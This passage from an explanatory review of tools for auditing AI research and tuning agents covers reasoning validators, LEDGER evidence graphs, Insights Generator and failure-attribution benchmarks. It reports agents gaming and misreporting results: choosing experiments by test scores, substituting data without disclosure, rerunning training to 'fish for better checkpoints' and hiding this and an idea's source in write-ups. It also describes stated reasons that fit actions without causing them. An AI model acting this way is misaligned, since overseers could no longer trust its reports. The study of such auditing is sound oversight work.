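| Reasoning that does not match the action | 6 | 0 | 1 |
| Total correct | 45 (75%) | 17 (28%) | 16 (27%) |

The validator did much better than either alternative. But if the test had only required telling valid reasoning from invalid, a program that called all 60 pieces invalid would have scored 80%.

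The validator did worst on mismatches between reasoning and action, missing half of them. Du and colleagues attribute the remaining errors mainly to cases where the reasoning was partly right but fitted the action poorly. Some mismatches in a tuning log should be easier to catch. If the agent writes that it is lowering the learning rate, ordinary code can check this by comparing the old and new configurations. It is harder to decide whether a change from four layers to six fits a stated wish to "keep the model small".

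### Alternatives that nobody trained

Du and colleagues considered 45 alternative decisions for the Counterfactual Analyzer, 15 each in preprocessing, feature engineering and model selection, and none involving hyperparameters. They report that the alternatives changed the final metric by −4.9% to +8.3%, and that the choice of model had the largest average effect.

The researchers first describe these as reruns of the affected parts of the pipeline. But in their section on computing requirements, they refer to a "counterfactual performance simulation" and give the analyser's running time as 0.34 milliseconds, which is too short to train a model. The range of −4.9% to +8.3% therefore probably comes from a simulation and should not count as evidence of how such decisions affect real models.

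The Model Quality Assessor, by contrast, did run trained models, and this took up 98.5% of the evaluation agent's time. Du and colleagues tried it on AutoGluon, an AutoML system without a language-model agent. AutoGluon's model predicted prices well on a housing dataset, but its error rose by 391% when the researchers deleted 30% of the input values. A tuning agent that looks only at validation scores could easily choose a model with such a weakness. The check would expose the weakness but not the agent's reasons for choosing the model.

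### Why a matching reason may not be the cause

Suppose that a better validator caught every mismatch. It still could not confirm that a reason which matches an action had led to it.

An agent might halve the learning rate in every trial, regardless of the results, and add whichever standard reason fits the latest ones. After a trial in which the validation loss rose, it would write, "Validation loss rose, so I lowered the learning rate." A validator would confirm that the loss rose and the learning rate fell, even though the rise had no effect on the agent's decision.

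After a trial in which the loss fell, the agent halves the learning rate again and writes that smaller steps should help now that the model is close to a good solution. That reason also agrees with the data and the action. The agent can pass the validator's checks in every trial, although none of its reasons influenced its choices. Replaying the trials with altered results would expose this lack of influence.

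A language model can also easily produce a reason that matches its configuration, because it writes both in a single answer, with the first already in its context when it writes the second. Agreement between the two mostly shows that the model can keep a short text consistent.

Mismatches between an agent's stated reasons and its logs are more informative than matches, so an auditor can still use a validator to find false reasons and decide which trials to replay first.

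### What the final paper leaves out

Many people who rely on an agent's work will read only its final report. In *The More You Automate, the Less You See*, Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah (2025) measured how much such readers miss. They studied Agent Laboratory and The AI Scientist v2, two systems that plan a machine-learning study, run the experiments and write the paper. They looked for four failures: choosing convenient benchmarks, letting test data leak into training, reporting only flattering metrics, and picking results by their test scores. To ensure that the systems could not have memorised any answers, they invented a task in which a program classifies strings of coloured shapes by a hidden rule.

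Some choices depended on factors that a careful researcher would not give as a reason. When Agent Laboratory was asked to pick four benchmarks from a randomly ordered list of 20, it took the first four in 82% of the runs in which it made a choice. The AI Scientist v2 drew 47% of its picks from the easiest group of benchmarks when it could see the best earlier score on each one, and 18% when it could not.

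For the leakage test, the researchers gave wrong labels to 20% or 30% of the test examples, so a method that had not trained on those examples should score no more than about 80% or 70%, respectively. They found no sign that either system trained on the test data. Yet The AI Scientist v2 reported 100% accuracy in three of its 20 runs. It had replaced the supplied data with a subset or with data it had created, and it did not always disclose this in its papers.

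The test most relevant to tuning checks whether a system selects experiments by their test scores. The AI Scientist v2 and Agent Laboratory both score their finished experiments to decide which to build on or report. Luo and colleagues gave each system five experiments, then reversed the order of the test scores without changing the training and validation scores. The AI Scientist v2 had never chosen the experiment with the worst training and validation scores, but it chose that experiment 49% of the time once it had the best test score. For Agent Laboratory, the share rose from 1% to 10%. Because this input intervention changed only the test scores, it shows that the selection depends on them. Test scores should play no part in selection, and a tuning agent that used them this way would report inflated scores.

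The researchers then had a language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, audit 200 projects for each failure. Half of the projects contained the failure, so random guessing would be right 50% of the time.

| Failure | Correct with the paper alone | Correct with paper, logs and code | Sound projects wrongly flagged with logs and code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Convenient benchmarks | 57.5% | 72.5% | 42% |
| Data leakage | 45.5% | 80.0% | 22% |
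| Flattering metrics | 49.0% | 73.5% | 29% |
| Selection by test score | 53.5% | 70.0% | 27% |
| Overall | 51.4% | 74.0% | 30% |

The auditing model did no better than chance when given only the paper, but much better when also given the logs and code. Luo and colleagues recommend that journals and conferences require both for AI-generated research. The table does not separate the effect of the logs from that of the code.

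The auditing model still flagged 30% of sound projects and missed about 22% of the failures. Real cases of leakage and metric misuse were scarce, so the researchers planted some by editing the code and changing the logs to match. The planted leaks can be found in the code, which may be why accuracy improved most for leakage. Subtler leaks by an agent could be harder to catch.

### Write-ups that hide the reruns

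Much newer models also write misleading reports. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) summarises a test that the research group Epoch AI published in October 2026, in which agents had to invent a method for the later stages of training a language model. Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol each had 3,000 hours of processor time. Their methods were compared with SDPO, a recent human invention that neither model had seen. Sol's method achieved 15% of SDPO's improvement after an adjustment for its slower training, and Fable 5's method did not help at all.

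When the two agents stopped making progress, they repeated almost identical training runs until chance produced better scores. In its transcript, Fable 5 described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints" (saved copies of the model). Both write-ups suggested success, but Fable 5's mentioned the reruns only in passing and only for some metrics, and Sol's did not mention them.

If one configuration's scores have a standard deviation of 0.5 percentage points across runs, the best of ten runs will average almost 0.8 points above the true mean. A reader who sees only the best score will mistake those 0.8 points for progress. A record like Wong's ledger, with one entry for every trial, would show the reader all ten scores.

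The transcripts also exposed omissions about where ideas came from. GPT-6 Astra, which Owen and Bye also tested, built its method on a partial version of SDPO, which was probably in its training data. It did not mention SDPO by name, although it had searched the project's code for "SDPO". Owen and Bye note that the write-ups were not directly untrue, because the agents had left out the inconvenient parts. A tool that checks each sentence for accuracy would miss this kind of deception, so an auditor also has to check the log for anything the report leaves out.

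Fable 5's remark about fishing is a stated reason and could be as unreliable as any other. But the evidence against the write-up does not depend on the remark, because the repeated runs are in the log whatever the motive was.

### From a claim back to its evidence

A final report from a tuning agent might claim that a learning rate of 0.02 worked best. To check this in a long transcript, a reviewer has to find the trials that used 0.02, the files they produced and any test of the result. Kim, Miao and Liu (2026), in *LEDGER*, published a tool in August 2026 that draws these connections as a graph. (LEDGER is short for Layered Evidence and Decision Graphs for Execution Review, and it is not a ledger in the sense used so far.)

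LEDGER runs beside an unmodified coding agent and builds the graph in three layers:

1. Ordinary code copies the agent's transcript unchanged and sorts it into records of messages, tool calls, results and files.
2. A language model groups related records into pieces of evidence, such as a command with its output. Files, tables and plots get entries of their own.
3. The model groups the evidence into phases of work, such as inspecting data, carrying out a step, validating a result or making a claim.

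The language model also adds labelled links. A script "uses" a data file and "produces" a plot, a change can be "checked by" a test run, and a result "supports" a claim. The reviewer starts from a claim, follows the links backwards and opens the original records.

Kim and colleagues demonstrate this on two sessions with OpenAI's coding agent Codex. In the first, the agent analysed hourly air-quality data. Its script crashed because a software package was missing, so the agent repaired the script and reran it. The graph connects the final claim about daily pollution patterns with the plot, the repaired script and the earlier crash.

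In the second session, the agent added a function to NetworkX, a Python library for working with networks. The agent's final message reported one passing test run. The graph showed that the first version had passed its tests before the agent looked into how the function should handle missing nodes, and that a separate test covered the later repair to that handling. A reviewer could see which test supported which part of the claim.

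These demonstrations do not measure accuracy. Kim and colleagues did not test whether the graph helps reviewers find more errors or find them faster. They acknowledge that the language model's groupings and links can be incomplete, unstable or wrong, and therefore keep the original records visible.

LEDGER uses "informs" for links where an earlier result shapes a later plan or action. A language model draws these links after reading the agent's own account, so they may only repeat the agent's stated reasons. For example, a link from unstable trial 11 to the lower learning rate in trial 12 may show only that the agent gave the instability as its reason, not that the instability influenced the choice. Links between files and the commands that wrote them are safer to rely on, because an auditor can check them without knowing the agent's motives.

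### Testing a hypothesis on every run

An auditor who sees the same odd choice in three logs cannot tell whether it is a habit or a coincidence. *Insights Generator* (Manglik, Kalmath and colleagues, first published in May 2026) describes a Scale AI system that uses separate language-model agents to find such patterns and to test them. Agents called scouts read a sample of the logs and propose hypotheses. Others, called investigators, each test one hypothesis by extracting the relevant feature from every log and comparing groups, such as successful and failed runs. They then mark the hypothesis as confirmed, refuted or inconclusive. A coordinating agent reports only the confirmed findings, with counts and references to individual logs.

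The counts make findings easier to check, but they can be less informative than they look. In one reported finding, an agent answered expert-level exam questions with the help of Python code. In 94 of the 112 wrong answers that used Python, the code ran without errors but implemented the wrong mathematics. Faulty mathematics is close to the only possible explanation when an answer is wrong and the code did not crash. It is more useful to know that the agent cross-checked its work in 19 of these cases and never caught the mistake.

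Manglik and colleagues tested whether the reports help people, which few developers of such tools have done. They asked 12 software engineers to improve an agent that edits spreadsheets. Six received a report from Insights Generator and six received one from Claude Code with several sub-agents, and none knew which system had written theirs. The unmodified agent solved 27.0% of the test tasks. After an hour and a half, the engineers raised this to an average of 57.4% with the Insights Generator report and 43.2% with the Claude Code report. A difference this large would arise by chance less than 2% of the time.

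On a second, harder set of tasks, the two groups of eight engineers averaged 20.5% and 18.4%, and the unmodified agent scored 19.4%. Twelve experts rated the individual findings in the two spreadsheet reports without knowing their source. They gave the reports nearly equal scores, 4.25 and 4.22 out of 5, but agreed poorly with one another. Everyone in a group worked from the same report, so the large gain on spreadsheets could be due to one especially useful report, and another run of the same system might produce a weaker one.

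For tuning agents, this approach could be used to test a stated reason statistically. Suppose that across 500 trials the agent lowered the learning rate after 80% of unstable runs and 30% of smooth ones. This would fit its claim that it responds to instability. But high learning rates often cause instability, so an agent that lowers every high learning rate would produce the same pattern. An auditor could reduce this problem by comparing unstable and smooth runs that used similar learning rates, but would have to edit the prompts to remove it entirely.

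The analysis took 48 minutes on average and cost about $44 in language-model fees, or about $174 for the longer logs of the harder tasks. A company that runs thousands of trials can afford this, but many small tuning runs cost less than the analysis.

### Finding the step that went wrong

When a run fails, developers want to know which step to fix. *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (2025) introduced Who&When, a benchmark of 184 failed runs in which several agents worked together. A language model reads each log and names the agent and the step responsible. Its answer is compared with the earliest error that led to the failure, as identified by people who studied the run. Early methods found the right step in about a quarter of the shorter runs and less than a tenth of the longer ones.

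The latest models do better but still miss often. Zheng, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems*, published these results in October 2026:

| Model | Correct step, short runs (9 steps on average) | Correct step, long runs (29 steps on average) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 52.4% | 35.7% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 50.8% | 25.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 50.8% | 35.7% |
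| Claude Opus 4.8 | 46.0% | 39.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 42.9% | 28.6% |

The percentages for the long runs are all multiples of 1/28, which suggests that the researchers tested only 28 long runs. With so few runs, the order of the models in that column means little.

To find the step where a run went wrong, *DeFA* (Deng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) has a language model work out which steps used the results of earlier ones, then trace suspicious steps back to their sources and forward to their effects. In one run, an agent downloaded a table of films at step 12, a second agent overlooked one of the films at step 16, and the wrong total appeared at step 19. DeFA correctly picked step 16. With the open model GLM-5.2, it found the right step in 52.7% of the 184 runs. The best of seven other methods reached 43.5% with the same model, and giving the model the whole log reached 17.9%.

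On 300 runs from a newer benchmark, Who&When Pro, the same method scored 80.3%, and GLM-5.2 scored 69.7% when simply given the whole log. The choice of benchmark therefore makes more difference than the choice of method. *ReCast* (2026) explains that Who&When Pro's creators inserted errors into successful runs and kept only the runs that then failed. This makes the benchmark's correct answers far more reliable, because each inserted error is known to have changed the outcome. The errors may also be easier to find, if they stand out from the steps around them. *CoEvo-RSI* (2026) leaves out the benchmark's single-agent runs because models already solve nearly all of them. Most tuning agents also work alone, but their natural mistakes may be much harder to find than inserted ones.

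Some failures cannot be located because the log records too little. *Seeing the Whole Elephant* (2026) reports that at least 21% of the original Who&When cases record only what the agents wrote, and that a developer would also need to see what they read to identify the cause reliably. *TelemetrySuffBench* (2026) cites that study as finding gains of up to 76.5% when the log is complete. For a tuning agent, this is another reason to store the exact prompt for each trial.

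High scores can also come from a regularity in the answers. Naagarajan and Streif (2026), in *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution*, studied agents that handle customers' airline and shopping requests. A program that always named the last step, without reading anything, was right in 67% to 96% of cases, depending on the dataset. Most of these agents had failed by giving up, and the labels place such a failure at the point where the agent stopped. The researchers therefore subtract the accuracy of the best such rule from a method's score:

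gain = accuracy of the method − accuracy of the best rule that uses only the step's position

By this measure, none of the methods tested showed any gain on failures where the agent gave up, but several published methods kept a clear advantage on other data.

Naagarajan and Streif also replayed every failed run to look for a step after which success was no longer possible. They found one in only 66 of 596 failures, or 11%. In the others, the agent could still have succeeded when it stopped. Disappointing tuning runs may often lack such a step too. For example, Ferreira and colleagues' restricted agent barely moved from its starting configuration. None of its trials ruined the run, so a tool that has to name one responsible step would give a misleading answer.

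Language models can also be poor at judging whether a run failed at all. In the same study, a Mistral model with 24 billion parameters labeled 99% of the runs as failures, and its confidence in each verdict did not help distinguish real failures from successes.

An auditing model's answer may also leave out information that the model has computed. Zheng and colleagues trained simple classifiers, called probes, on the internal values of seven small open models as they processed failed runs. For a seven-billion-parameter Qwen model, the probe found the right step in 47.6% of the short runs, while the model's own answers were right in at most 14.3%. The researchers conclude that the models contain more information about the failure than their answers reveal. However, only the probes had learned from labelled examples, so a probe could have learned where in a run the labelled step tends to fall.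 Zheng and colleagues do not compare the probes with a rule based only on position, which would show how much of the advantage this explains.
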